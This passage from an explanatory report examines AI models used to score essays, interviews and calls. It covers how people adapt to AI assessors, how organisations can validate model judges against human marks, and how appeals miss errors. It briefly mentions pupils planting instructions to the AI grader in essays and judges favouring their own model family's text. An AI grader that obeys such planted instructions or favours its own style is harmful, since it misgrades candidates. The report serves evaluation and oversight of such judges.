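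People can exaggerate on a rating scale without penalty, so the researchers also used a task with a real reward, a place in a paid research pool. Participants ranked eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them. The ranks of the four analytical attributes add up to 10 if they all come first, 26 if they all come last and 18 if the two kinds are evenly mixed. The median total was 16 for people who expected an algorithm to assess them and 18 for those who expected a person. In a later version, the researchers asked some people to write down why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotions and intuition. This reversed the shift toward analytical attributes, which those people ranked lower than people with a human assessor did. Telling applicants that an AI would do the early stages and a person would make the final decision roughly halved the shift.

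The effects are modest. The two-stage study found a difference of 0.26 standard deviations, which means a random person facing an AI would describe themselves as more analytical than a random person facing a human about 57% of the time. Goergen and colleagues repeated the basic experiment four times with 1,424 people and found the effect each time, ranging from 0.22 to 0.72 standard deviations. These replications came from the same team. A trial with 278 applicants on the freelancing site Upwork found a difference of 0.25, but the researchers couldn't guarantee random assignment.

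The studies also measured only how people described themselves, so they don't show whether an AI would have scored the more analytical descriptions higher. People were adapting to their beliefs about the judge, which can be wrong. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid 208 people in the United States to write captions for 20 photographs. They told each person whether ChatGPT or a graduate student would grade the captions, and offered a $1 bonus for each caption in the top 30% for its photograph.

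People who expected ChatGPT to grade their captions wrote longer ones than people who expected a human (251 characters against 229) and took less time (85 seconds against 94). They also pasted text into 20.1% of their captions, compared with 10.4% for the other group. The researchers took pasting as a sign of outside help, possibly from a chatbot. GPT-4o and three graduate students then graded every caption out of 9. GPT-4o gave lower grades to the people who had expected ChatGPT (6.05 against 6.32). The graduate students gave them slightly higher grades (5.07 against 4.97) because they rewarded length and pasted text. Among captions of equal length, both GPT-4o and the students preferred those by people who had expected a human.

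The people writing for ChatGPT got lower ratings from it than the people who weren't. Candidates who take several tests and see their marks would have more chance to learn what works.

The evidence on students is thinner. In *Undergraduates' Writing Styles Do Not Vary By Perceived Human or AI Grader*, Governale, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) gave 110 undergraduates a short assessment based on an essay from the ACT, an American college admissions test. They found no difference in style between students who expected an AI grader and those who expected a human one. But a study with 110 people split evenly between the two groups would detect an effect as small as the one on Upwork only about a quarter of the time.

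Job applicants say they adapt their answers when software conducts and assesses their interviews. In *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (2026), 41 Reddit users and nine interviewees described deliberately using particular keywords. One Reddit user thought success was "less about being honest and more about hitting the right phrases". These accounts show that applicants try to tailor their answers to the software, but not whether this works.

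Some applicants leave, which also changes the pool. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, randomly assigned more than 3,000 applicants for technology jobs to different kinds of interview. Compared with no interview, recorded interviews, in which people answer set questions without an interviewer, reduced the share who continued with their application by about 53%. Live online interviews reduced it by 20%. The researchers attribute the loss to the recorded format, which applicants saw as less fair and more competitive, so the loss isn't an effect of AI scoring. A commercial AI tool's scores for the completed interviews predicted people's employment a year later at least twice as well as recruiters' scores did. An employer could therefore get better scores from such a tool and still lose good applicants because of the recorded format that usually comes with it.

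### Using a model and being scored by one

Writing can move towards a model's style because a model wrote some of it, or because the writer wants a better mark from a model. These causes can mix, as in the caption experiment, where expecting a machine grader made people more likely to paste text. But a lot of writing would move towards model style even if no model marked anything, because so many people use chatbots to write.

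Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, tested the effect of use alone. They took 1,375 student essays from a public collection and had GPT-5-mini rewrite each one under three different instructions. It also wrote 1,375 essays from scratch. GPT-5 then scored all 6,875 essays on their structure. Cohesion, meaning how well sentences and paragraphs connect, became much more uniform. Under the instruction "Please improve this essay", the standard deviation of the cohesion scores fell from 0.47 to 0.22, so the share of the variance that disappeared was

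1 − (0.22 / 0.47)² = 0.78

The other two instructions removed 68% and 69%. The least cohesive third of the essays rose from an average of 2.09 to 4.07 out of 5, and the most cohesive third rose from 3.49 to 4.12, so the gap between them shrank from 1.40 points to 0.05.

Rewriting made the essays more varied in how many viewpoints they considered. The depth of their arguments became more uniform when the instruction to the model was vague, but its variance almost doubled when the instruction asked for a stronger argument and counterarguments. So how similar the essays become depends partly on what the writer asks for.

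The experiment did not test students using a chatbot, who might reject some suggestions and rewrite others. The scores also came from a model closely related to the one that did the rewriting. A judge that gives about 4 to almost any tidy essay would produce the same drop in variance even if the essays still differed in ways that a teacher would notice. But studies with real writers suggest a similar effect. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites an experiment in which people who wrote argumentative essays with a model produced less varied essays than people who wrote alone. In another, ideas from a model improved individual stories but made them more similar to one another.

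People seem to lose much of a model's style when they stop using it. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), researchers randomly gave some students access to AI while they learned about a topic and wrote an essay. AI access raised the researchers' measure of AI-written text by 22.2 percentage points. A week later, the students wrote another essay without AI, and the difference between the groups was 0.7 points, which could easily be chance. The students who had used AI still wrote better essays in the second session, so they apparently kept some of what they had learned about the topic.

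Speech is better evidence of a lasting change of habit than writing, because people can't paste text into a conversation. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes an analysis of about 740,000 hours of podcasts and 360,000 academic talks, in which words that ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve" and "meticulous", rose abruptly after its release. The analysis used a synthetic control, which estimates what would have happened without an event by combining comparable trends that the event didn't affect, and it attributed the rise to ChatGPT. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) is more cautious. It found a moderate rise in most such words in unscripted speech, but it had no such comparison, and some of the words were already becoming more common. The rise was much sharper in writing, which the researchers attributed largely to people using AI tools.

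The speakers in these studies weren't trying to get marks from a model, so their changing vocabulary is evidence about the effect of exposure to chatbots rather than the effect of scoring. To separate the two effects, an experiment would have to vary both whether people can use a chatbot and whether they expect a model to score them, which none of these studies did.

Widespread use of chatbots could also blur the differences between groups of writers. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) found weaker traces of authors' native languages in recent research papers than in older ones. Having a language model rewrite the abstracts weakened the traces more than the change between the two periods had. The researchers treat this as an upper limit on the effect, since few authors have a model rewrite everything. If a judge scores speakers of some languages too low because of features that a chatbot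 would remove, as Gemma may have done with Japanese and Korean speakers, those writers have a particular reason to use a chatbot.

### When convergence is improvement

People's work can become more alike because it is improving, as pupils' spelling does when they learn to spell. One way to check for improvement is to see whether the gain also appears on a measure that the model didn't produce.

Kumar and colleagues tested this kind of learning in their experiment on comforting a chatbot. After each of the first two conversations, some of the 968 participants got about 120 words of personal feedback from an AI coach, some watched two short videos by a human expert, some got both, and the rest got neither. The coach's feedback covered the same six behaviours the model judge scored in every conversation.

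The AI coach raised the overall score by 0.98 standard deviations, or 2.9 points on a scale from −12 to 12. The videos raised it by 0.55 standard deviations, and both together by 1.26. About 22% of the people with an AI coach improved by more than measurement error could explain, compared with 3% of those with no training.

GPT-4o was both the coach and the judge, so people might only have learned to meet its scoring criteria. To test this, the researchers showed 150 people pairs of conversations and asked which would make someone feel more heard. When the judge's scores were one point apart, the raters chose the higher-scoring conversation 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. They chose it 73% of the time when the gap was five points and 93% when it was ten. This is evidence that the score reflects something people value. But the paper says the coach's 2.9-point gain corresponds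 to raters preferring the later conversation about two-thirds of the time, while its own fitted curve gives about 58% for a gap of that size. The raters also compared conversations from across the experiment, not coached people's conversations before and after coaching.

The coaching hardly made people sound alike. Kumar and colleagues measured how different each message was from the most similar message by anyone else in the same situation, where 0 means identical in meaning. Randomly chosen human conversations scored about 0.44, and those in which a model did the comforting scored about 0.18 to 0.20. In the final conversation, people with an AI coach scored 0.011 below those without training, which could be chance. People who had both the coach and the videos scored 0.024 lower, a reliable difference but only about a tenth of the gap between human and model conversations. Participants copied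 one of the coach's full suggested phrases in just 1.3% of conversations. The empathy template that models often use didn't become more common among participants either.

This is probably because the coach commented on people's messages instead of writing them. In the essay experiment the model wrote the new text, so every essay ended up with the model's sentences. A school that wants pupils to improve without all writing the same way has some reason to prefer a tool that comments. But this coach taught only one definition of good support, under which an adviser loses marks for mentioning a parent's death. Unlike coaching, hiring the people with the best scores could produce a more uniform group even if nobody changed, because the highest-scoring tenth of human conversations scored only 0.35 to 0.38 for difference.

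The best evidence from the workplace comes from real customer calls. Fouarge, Fregin and colleagues (2025), in *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity*, studied a European financial company's call centre with 147 agents in five regional teams. Trainers had been choosing three calls per agent to discuss in regular one-to-one sessions. During 2023, the trainers of two teams began to receive data on every call from software that sorted transcripts into categories the company had defined. The agents could not see the data directly.

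Calls became about 60 seconds shorter, a fall of 9% to 10%. Customer satisfaction rose slightly, but the evidence for that rise is weak. Newer agents improved more (17%) than experienced ones (7%), so agents became more alike as they got faster. These gains don't depend on the software's scoring, because call length is timed and customers rate their own satisfaction. Experienced agents also used fewer filler and hedging words. In financial or legal advice, a hedge can be accurate, so an employer would want to know which hedges disappeared.

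A 2026 field experiment at an American software company is closer to a loop in which people see their own scores. *AI feedback helped some customer service agents in a workplace study* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes the results, which Abdulhalim, Kim, Ofek, Shalev and Tron published in the *International Journal of Research in Marketing*. Their model predicted customer satisfaction from the call transcript and features such as interruptions and call length. Some agents could see its daily feedback on a dashboard, while others received only the usual coaching.

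Making the feedback available had little effect overall, but agents who chose to look at it improved. They improved less if the dashboard also compared them with their team's average. The agents who looked may have been more motivated to begin with, so making everyone look might not help. The study also measured improvement by the model's predicted rating. If the model rates calls with fewer interruptions higher, agents who interrupt less will raise their ratings whether or not customers are happier. Three of the researchers had worked for the company, which doesn't invalidate the result but is another reason to check it against customers' own ratings.

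Knowing that feedback came from a model can also affect people's work. *Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback*, an earlier company experiment, found strong evidence that AI feedback raised productivity because its quality was better and, separately, that telling employees it came from an AI lowered productivity because they viewed it negatively.

### Which links researchers have observed

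| Link in the loop | What researchers have observed | What remains inferred |
|---|---|---|
| People learn what scores well | Feedback from a model can raise people's scores from a model | How well people work out an undisclosed judge's preferences from their marks |
| People adapt | They describe themselves differently and paste more text when they expect an AI assessor | Whether they keep adapting over many rounds |
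| The pool of work shifts | Writing has moved towards model style, and speech has moved a little | How much of the shift comes from scoring rather than chatbot use |
| The shifted pool becomes the norm | Almost nothing direct | Whether people who don't adapt lose marks as a result |

The incentive for the last link exists in some settings, since the judges in the résumé experiment by Xu and colleagues favoured summaries they had written themselves. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) warns that chatbots could make applications alike and create a feedback loop in which evaluators prefer model-written text, but presents this as a risk rather than a finding.

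The closest evidence comes from research publishing. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* cites an estimate that language models may have substantially altered between 6.5% and 16.9% of peer-review text at AI conferences. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that model-written reviews are already affecting the criteria reviewers apply to all papers, including those written without AI. However, this is a change in what reviewers look for, and it could happen even if the papers themselves stayed the same.

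At the University of Warwick, researchers found that the style of students' reports shifted after ChatGPT's launch in 2022. Having ChatGPT rewrite older reports changed their style in a similar way. But grades and examiners' feedback didn't change correspondingly. If examiners give no extra marks for the new style, students who keep the old one aren't penalized for it, however many classmates switch. A model judge that rewards polish might have scored the same reports differently.

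## How to check a model-set standard before and during use

An organisation can find most of the faults described so far by having people mark some of the same work and comparing their marks with the model's. It can do this before any score affects a candidate, and it has to keep doing it because models, prompts and candidates all change.

### Deciding what the score is for

Before collecting any marks, an organisation needs to write down what the score should measure, what shouldn't count towards it, and what will happen to people because of it. A firm that scores advisers' calls might write that the score measures whether the adviser acknowledged the client's situation and gave correct advice. It might add that accent, call length and choice of phrase shouldn't count, and that managers will use averages over 50 calls to offer coaching. This statement determines the later checks, because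 a firm that acts on averages needs those averages to be accurate, while an exam board with a pass mark needs accurate marks close to it.

Some uses of AI in scoring are against regulations. Ofqual, England's exams regulator, repeated in its January 2026 *Principles of AI use in marking* that using AI as the sole means of determining a student's mark breaks its rules.

The statement also helps decide which criteria a model should judge. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) describe a procedure for choosing judges, which they tried on an AI coach for dental hygiene students. They give a criterion to a model judge only if a rubric can define it, and they use ordinary code for anything with a checkable right answer.

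### A local sample, marked blind

The organisation then draws a random sample of its own candidates' work, and experts mark it without seeing the machine's marks. If staff picked the scripts by hand, the sample might not represent the rest. An expert who has just seen a machine mark of 62 may give a mark near 62, which would make the machine look more accurate than it is. Having two or three experts mark each script shows how much the experts differ.

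*BenGER* (2026), a test of AI systems on German legal problems, used this kind of design. For each of 15 tasks, the researchers chose one solution by a person, one by a person working with AI and one by a model. Three graders from a pool of five reviewed each solution blind. Mixing sources in the sample can also show whether a judge scores one source too generously.

The sample has to be local because results from elsewhere transfer poorly. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026) had 15 models with publicly available weights score 631 German-language answers to economics and medical tasks. They tried 523 combinations of model, prompt and task, and the best one varied by task and criterion. Prompts that included a transcript of the human raters' training did well in economics, while prompts that asked about one criterion at a time did well in medicine.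 The researchers recommend checking the scores against human marks for every task and criterion.

If an organisation tries several prompts, it can use half the human-marked scripts to choose one and the other half to check whether that prompt did well only by luck.

The comparison should cover the whole scale, since score compression can leave the average correct while the best and worst work get the wrong marks. For a checklist, it should count credit wrongly given separately from credit wrongly refused. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, built 210 answers to science questions out of sentences that either made a required point or made a similar but different one, so the correct verdicts were known in advance. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave credit for 10.4% of the missing points and refused credit for only 0.1% of those present. Five of the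 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of its 85 errors. The overall error rate of 4.7% would not have shown that the judge was lenient or which items to rewrite.

Results also need to be broken down by group, using the group difference measure. If a group wrote 50 of 1,000 scripts, a random sample of 100 will contain only about five of theirs, so the experts may need to mark all 50.

### The style-swap test

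The University of Cambridge press release *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, about the study by Corsi and colleagues, describes the models as rewarding "style over substance". To confirm that, the researchers would have had to change the essays' style while keeping the content the same, as a style-swap test does.

A person, or a model other than the judge, rewrites each script in a different style without adding, removing or correcting any point. An expert compares the two versions and discards any pair whose content differs. The judge then scores every version separately, in random order and without labels. If only the style changed and style is not part of the construct, any consistent difference in marks between the two versions is construct-irrelevant variance.

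In this invented example, six pupils explain in plain prose why a satellite stays in orbit. A chatbot rewrites their answers in its usual style, and an expert confirms that the physics is the same. The pass mark is 60.

| Script | Mark for original | Mark for rewritten version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48 | 55 | +7 |
| B | 53 | 58 | +5 |
| C | 58 | 63 | +5 |
| D | 62 | 65 | +3 |
| E | 69 | 71 | +2 |
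| F | 75 | 77 | +2 |

The changes average 4 marks, with a standard deviation of 2. The standard error, which measures how far the average might be from the true effect by chance, is 2 / √6, or 0.8, so the true effect is probably between 2 and 6 marks. Pupil C fails when the answer is in plain prose but passes when it is in a chatbot's prose. If rewriting raised the average style match from 0.3 to 0.8, the coefficient *c* in the illustrative equation would be about 4 / 0.5 = 8.

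The weaker scripts gained more, so adding 4 marks to every plainly written answer wouldn't fix the problem. But six scripts are too few to establish that pattern, and a real test should use at least several dozen.

Two further checks make the result easier to interpret. Scoring the originals twice shows how much the marks vary without any rewriting. Having experts mark both versions blind shows whether the rewriting made the explanations clearer to people. If the experts' marks rose by 1, that increase could be fair credit for clarity. In a test of English composition, the rewriting should switch between two styles that the rubric treats as equally good.

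### Whether a model may replace a marker

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* describes a test that gives an organisation a yes-or-no answer on whether a model is good enough to replace a human marker, which agreement figures don't show. The test leaves out one marker at a time and compares the model with that person. It needs at least three markers and 50 to 100 pieces of work.

Suppose markers A, B and C give an answer 12, 14 and 15 out of 20, and the model gives it 14. Distance here is the square root of the average squared gap from the other two marks.

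| Marker left out | Other two marks | That marker's distance | Model's distance | Did at least as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (12) | 14, 15 | 2.55 | 0.71 | Model |
| B (14) | 12, 15 | 1.58 | 1.58 | Both |
| C (15) | 12, 14 | 2.24 | 1.41 | Model |

Repeating this for every answer gives, for each marker, the share of answers on which the model did at least as well. The average of those shares is the advantage probability, ρ, which is the chance that the model's mark is at least as close to the other markers' marks as a randomly chosen marker's would be. This probability does not measure how likely the model's mark is to be right.

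A tie counts for both the model and the marker, so ρ can be well above 0.5 even when the model is no better than the markers. If the two tie on 70% of answers and split the rest evenly, ρ is 0.85. Ties are common on short scales, so when answers are scored from 0 to 2, a ρ of 0.85 is weak evidence that the model is better than the markers.

The yes-or-no decision allows for the lower cost of a model. The model beats a marker if

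ρ(marker) − ρ(model) < ε

by a statistically reliable amount, where ε is a margin chosen in advance, usually 0.15 for skilled markers. A model can therefore win while being slightly worse. Suppose the model does at least as well as a marker on 70% of answers, and the marker does at least as well as the model on 78%. The gap of 0.08 is inside the margin. With 100 answers it could easily be chance, so the model wouldn't win, but with 400 it probably would. The share of markers the model beats is the winning rate, ω, and the model passes if ω is at least 0.5.

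*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) used the test in a study of whether a two-hour workshop on AI helped 116 pupils at a French middle school solve science problems with a chatbot. GPT-4o scored the pupils' final answers as 0, 1 or 2, but only after the researchers had compared it with human markers on a random tenth of the material. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement, was 0.740 among the human markers and 0.752 with GPT-4o included, and ω was 1.00.

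The 1.00 means that GPT-4o beat every marker, allowing for the margin. It does not mean perfect accuracy or an advantage probability of 100%. The pupils had mostly used GPT-4o mini to work on the problems, so GPT-4o was judging answers that a model from the same family had helped to shape. A small preference for such answers could fit inside the margin.

A pass means little if the human markers hardly agree. In the study by Baumartz and colleagues, 90 of the 103 criteria had at least one combination of model and prompt that passed, although only 42% of all the combinations tested did. One of those 90 criteria was whether an answer about energy saving reached a clear conclusion, and the trained raters' alpha on it was 0.035, barely better than chance. Only 5 of the 31 economics criteria had at least tentatively acceptable human agreement, and the researchers note that low agreement is easier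 for a model to match.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), by some of the designers of the original test, adapts it for cases where different people mark different scripts, as in most large exams. The test repeatedly draws three human marks for each item, replaces one with the model's mark and recalculates the agreement. The model passes if agreement doesn't fall by more than a tenth of the human disagreement. If the human markers' agreement is 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, so agreement with the model included has to be reliably above 0.56.

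Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 collections of human-labelled text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt, the models passed in 35.3% of the 201 pairings of model and collection, and about 100 items were often enough to reach a decision. In simulations, a model that answered at random could pass when human agreement was below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when agreement is below 0.2.

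In a simulation with two groups of markers who held different views of the right answer, a model that followed the larger group passed the test at high rates, although it didn't represent the smaller one. If an exam has examiners from two traditions, a single overall pass could hide that the model represents only one of them. Running the test separately for each group avoids this problem.

### Correcting an average with a human-marked sample

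A model that isn't good enough to mark individual people can still help to estimate an average. Suppose a local authority wants the mean mark for 1,000 scripts. The machine marks them all, with a mean of 60. People also mark 100 scripts chosen at random, and their marks are on average 3 higher than the machine's for the same scripts. The corrected estimate is

machine mean for all scripts + average of (human mark − machine mark) in the sample = 60 + 3 = 63

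If the differences have a standard deviation of 8, the standard error is 8 / √100 = 0.8, so human markers would probably have given a mean between 61.4 and 64.6.

The correction gives a more precise result than averaging the same human marks would. If human marks have a standard deviation of 12, the mean of 100 of them has a standard error of 1.2, and people would have to mark 225 scripts to reduce it to 0.8. The machine helps because its marks partly reflect the differences between scripts. If the gaps between human and machine marks varied more than the human marks themselves, the authority would do better without the machine.

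The estimate of 63 is of little use for judging any one pupil. Adding 3 marks to every script removes the average error, but the differences between the model's marks and a person's still have a standard deviation of 8. If those differences follow a bell curve, about a third of the scripts will be more than 8 marks from the mark a person would have given. Some of that gap comes from the human markers' own inconsistency, but a pupil whose corrected mark is 55 could easily have got 63 from a person.

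By the same arithmetic, small groups are hard to check. With five scripts from a group in the sample, the standard error of that group's correction is 8 / √5, or 3.6 marks, which is larger than the correction. The method also requires a random sample. If teachers sent in the scripts whose machine marks looked wrong, the average difference would describe only those scripts.

### What consistency cannot show

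Human marks are expensive, so there is a temptation to rely on statistics that need only the machine's own marks. Zhu used the constructed science answers to test three of them, all from the branch of statistics that examiners use to assess exams. Because the correct verdicts were known, Zhu could also calculate each statistic for a perfect marker. These are the results with a pass mark of five points out of ten:

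| Statistic | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Perfect marker |
|---|---|---|
| KR-20 | 0.522 | 0.523 |
| Dependability index | 0.600 | 0.543 |
| Livingston–Lewis accuracy | 0.812 | 0.781 |
| Pass or fail decisions that were correct | 92.8% | 100% |

The flawed judge scores higher than the perfect marker on two of the three statistics. KR-20 measures internal consistency. It rises when answers that make one point on a checklist also tend to make the others, which depends mostly on the answers. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.7%, Zhu moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 just by making the answers vary more in quality. The dependability index depends on how far scores are from the pass mark. The Livingston–Lewis figure treats the ten points as a sample from a larger set, so its error includes the chance that ten other points would have given a different result.

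These statistics correctly describe the answers, checklist and judge together, but with one judge and one prompt they can't isolate the judge's effect. Assessing the judge requires either correct marks for comparison or a deliberate change to the judge, such as several wordings of the same instruction. Zhu's evidence comes from one model and from answers assembled sentence by sentence, and the judge's output was unusable for 30 of the 210. These limits don't affect the argument about what the statistics can separate.

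Repeating the marking or adding more models doesn't rule out an error, since the same error can appear in every run and every model.

Checks without human marks can still help rule out judges. DeShong and colleagues looked for missing, off-scale or constant scores, compared three judges run on their own computers with two commercial ones, and tested whether any judge favoured models from its own family. They found that some of the coaching responses had been cut off, and that one commercial judge flagged invented facts in responses where no other judge did. That judge may have been wrong, or the others may have missed the inventions. Only an expert could tell which, and the blind expert grading that the researchers propose as the last step hasn't happened yet.

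In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), Han, Shin and colleagues had five models interpret what teachers and interviewers meant in research interviews, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the interpretations. Its scores followed the broad trend of human ratings across the five models but differed substantially in size from the human ratings. The researchers recommend using such scores to screen out poor models, not to replace human judgement.

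### AI judges beside teachers

No More Marking, a British company, keeps human marking going alongside the machine's. Its method is comparative judgement. According to No More Marking's *What is Comparative Judgement and why does it work?*, a judge looks at two pieces of writing and decides which is better, without a rubric, and an algorithm combines many such decisions into a scale. The usual model behind such scales is

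P(A beats B) = e^(a − b) / (1 + e^(a − b))

where a and b are the two scripts' positions. A script 1.7 units ahead of another should win about 85% of the time, and the algorithm finds the positions that best fit all the decisions.

Comparative judgement has advantages even without AI. *Comparative Judgement*, a review by the exam board AQA, points out that many examiners see each script, so one rogue judgement can't decide a result. It cites reliability figures of 0.73 to 0.99, which measure consistency and are higher than examiners usually achieve with a mark scheme.

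*The black box of AI assessment* (Christodoulou and Wheadon, April 2026) describes the company's first year with AI judges. Models make 90% of the decisions. Teachers make the other 10%, which is enough for a person to see every script twice. On creative writing, two people choose the same script about 85% of the time, and the AI judges agree with people 82–83% of the time. Christodoulou and Wheadon also report that pupils' results from one session to the next correlated about as strongly in schools with AI judges as in schools with human judges.

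Christodoulou is No More Marking's director of education and Wheadon is its chief executive. Their article ends by offering free credits for the product, which the company says over 1,400 schools use. The article's figures come from the company's own data, without enough detail for an outsider to check them.

The 85% figure is the right kind of benchmark because it measures how often people agree. But it depends on which pairs the judges saw, since almost anyone can choose correctly between a very good script and a very poor one. The gap of two or three points also doesn't show where the extra disagreements fall. They could be scattered at random or concentrated among pupils who write well in an unusual style.

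Other evidence in the article has a similar weakness. In Australian schools, the AI judges' results showed writing improving quickly and then more slowly with age, as earlier research would predict. Older pupils generally write more, so a judge that partly rewarded length could produce a similar curve. Christodoulou and Wheadon give essay length as an example of something a machine could measure reliably without measuring writing quality.

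No More Marking's *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* attributes all the very large disagreements between people and AI, across nearly 200,000 pieces of writing, to human error. Christodoulou says most happened because people pressed the wrong button or were misled by bad handwriting. So it makes sense to investigate a large disagreement before assuming the AI is wrong. A systematic preference for a style would instead appear as a small shift in thousands of close decisions.

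The company could detect such a shift by analysing the teachers' 10% of decisions separately. If teachers see each script twice and do a tenth of the judging, each script is judged about 20 times. For 1,000 scripts, that makes 10,000 comparisons, 1,000 of them by teachers. At the company's figure of 27 to 34 seconds each, the teachers' share takes about eight hours in total. Those 1,000 decisions are enough to test whether people and AI differ about boys and girls, long and short scripts, or plain and polished ones, though two decisions per script are far too few to correct one pupil's result. The AI makes nine-tenths of the decisions behind the scale, so most of any bias in the scale would come from the AI and could go unnoticed without such a test.

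The human share also has a more immediate use in catching attempts to game the AI. When a reader worried that pupils would write instructions to the AI in their essays, No More Marking replied that teachers would see every script and could flag such tricks. Christodoulou and Wheadon list gaming among the problems they still have to work on, along with unusual responses, links to results in other subjects, and the effect on teaching.

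### After every change of model or prompt

A check applies only to the combination of model, prompt and task that the organisation tested. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) compared several models with human graders on national exam essays. On the 12th-grade essays, GPT-4.1's total marks averaged 4.68 points above the human average of 13.92 out of 27. Most of the other models also gave higher marks than the human graders on average, though by less, and both Gemini models gave slightly lower marks on the 9th-grade essays. If a school set its pass mark using one model and then switched to another, its pass rate could change sharply even if the pupils were no better or worse than the year before.

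If the organisation keeps the human-marked scripts, it can test the new model on them and on the style-swapped pairs before switching, and compare the results with the old ones at each level of the scale and for each group. It also needs to record which model and prompt produced each score, because a supplier may update or withdraw a model on its own timetable. DeShong and colleagues warn that a chosen judge can be out of date within months.

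Old scripts gradually lose their value as a test. If staff keep adjusting a prompt until it does well on the same 100 scripts, they will end up with one that suits those scripts. Candidates also adapt to what they think the judge rewards, so last year's work may not contain this year's tricks. Replacing part of the sample at every exam session with new scripts that experts mark blind deals with both problems. If the model and the experts then agree less, although the model and prompt are the same, either the candidates' work or the experts' marking has changed. Having the experts re-mark some of the old scripts will help show which.

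## What a working appeal needs

A model judge can pass every check on its averages and still give some people the wrong score. Yeadon and colleagues had models mark essays that had averaged 66.3 from human markers. Models given only the mark scheme averaged 53.6. Adding five example essays from across the human range raised the models' average to 64.0, but their marks were less spread out than the human marks, with a standard deviation of 4.3 against 6.1. A judge could get that close to the human average by learning which marks are usual, without learning to tell a good essay from a weak one, and could then give an essay worth 80 a mark in the 60s.

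Someone has to notice such an error and ask for human review, in which a person with the authority to change the disputed score assesses it again.

### How a teacher found the Massachusetts errors

In 2025, software gave the wrong score to about 1,400 of the 750,000 essays that pupils in Massachusetts wrote for MCAS, the state's school tests. According to *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025), a Boston.com article, a teacher at an elementary school in Lowell noticed in July that some scores didn't fit the essays. The district's assistant superintendent, Wendy Crocker-Roberge, looked at three essays, and two of the scores seemed to be off by one and two points. The third essay had received 0 out of 7, and she gave it 6. The state's testing contractor, Cognia, then investigated and had the affected essays rescored, and the state blamed a temporary technical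 fault. The state said the errors affected an average of one or two students' scores in each of 145 districts, although 1,400 essays across 145 districts is nearly ten per district.

The state already had people score 10% of the essays as a check on the software. If that sample was random, it included about 140 of the wrongly scored essays. Even if each score was 6 points too low, they would have lowered the average for the sample's 75,000 essays by only 140 × 6 / 75,000, or about 0.01 points. Checking individual essays for large gaps between the human and software scores could have found the errors, but the wrong scores still reached schools.

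The teacher could spot the errors only because the school had the essays. *Using MCAS Early Release Data* (2025), a set of training slides from the Massachusetts education department (DESE), shows that schools receive about half of the essays for grades 3 to 8. The slides also list essays as "hand-scored" items. That may just be an old label, but a teacher who took it literally would have had no reason to suspect the software.

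### Why most errors survive appeals

Suppose a judge scores 1,000 people and gets 200 of them wrong, 100 too low and 100 too high. Of the 100 people scored too low, 20 appeal, and so do 45 of the other 900. Reviewers correct 90% of the wrongly low scores they see and leave every other score unchanged. As a result, 18 of the 65 appeals succeed (28%), and 182 of the 200 errors remain.

| Share of people with wrongly low scores who appeal | Appeals | Corrections | Success rate | Errors left |
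|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in five | 65 | 18 | 28% | 182 |
| Half | 95 | 45 | 47% | 155 |
| All | 145 | 90 | 62% | 110 |

Most of the errors in the last row are scores that are too high, which hardly anybody has a reason to challenge. The success rate of appeals more than doubles down the table although the judge is equally inaccurate in every row, so it can't show how often the judge is wrong. The share of all scores that appeals changed can't show this either. In the first row, appeals changed 1.8% of the scores, but 20% were wrong. An organisation that wants to know its error rate has to review a random sample of scores, including those of people who are content with them.

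### Who gets a second look in Texas

According to the Texas Education Agency, an automated engine has given the first score to written answers on STAAR, the state tests in Texas, since December 2023, and people score at least a quarter of the answers. Its developers fitted the engine, which isn't a chatbot, to thousands of answers that people had scored, as with older scoring programs. A pupil who disagrees with its score still has to get a person to review the answer.

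*STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026) reports 2,758 requests to rescore written reading answers in spring 2024, 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. People did all the rescoring. By the end of July 2025, nearly 6,200 scores had changed, about 28% of the tests submitted (*Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*, The Dallas Morning News, 2025). In 2026 the state raised more than 13,300 scores, or 21%. The rate would fall like this if schools first submitted the answers whose scores looked most clearly wrong, then moved on to doubtful ones.

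San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026), a reprint of Menchaca's report, adds that scores changed on less than 0.5% of all written reading answers. Like the 1.8% in the invented example, this figure leaves out wrong scores that nobody challenged. Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026) reports that more than 250 districts and charter networks submitted requests in 2026, and that nearly 90% of them had at least one score raised. Texas has about 1,200 districts and charter networks, so roughly four in five submitted no requests. At least one of those, North East, had reviewed its scores and decided that requests wouldn't help.

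A rescore costs $50 if the score stays the same and nothing if it rises. A parent acting alone would have had about a four in five chance of losing the $50 at the 2026 success rate. The principal of Thomas Jefferson High School in Dallas, where most families have low incomes, told The Dallas Morning News that parents there were unlikely to take that risk. The district took the risk for them and submitted 5,420 tests in 2025. Of those, 35% came back higher, and the other 65% would have cost about $176,000 at $50 each. At Thomas Jefferson, 22 of 59 tests rose and seven students went from failing their English exam to passing it, so some no longer had to take remedial English.

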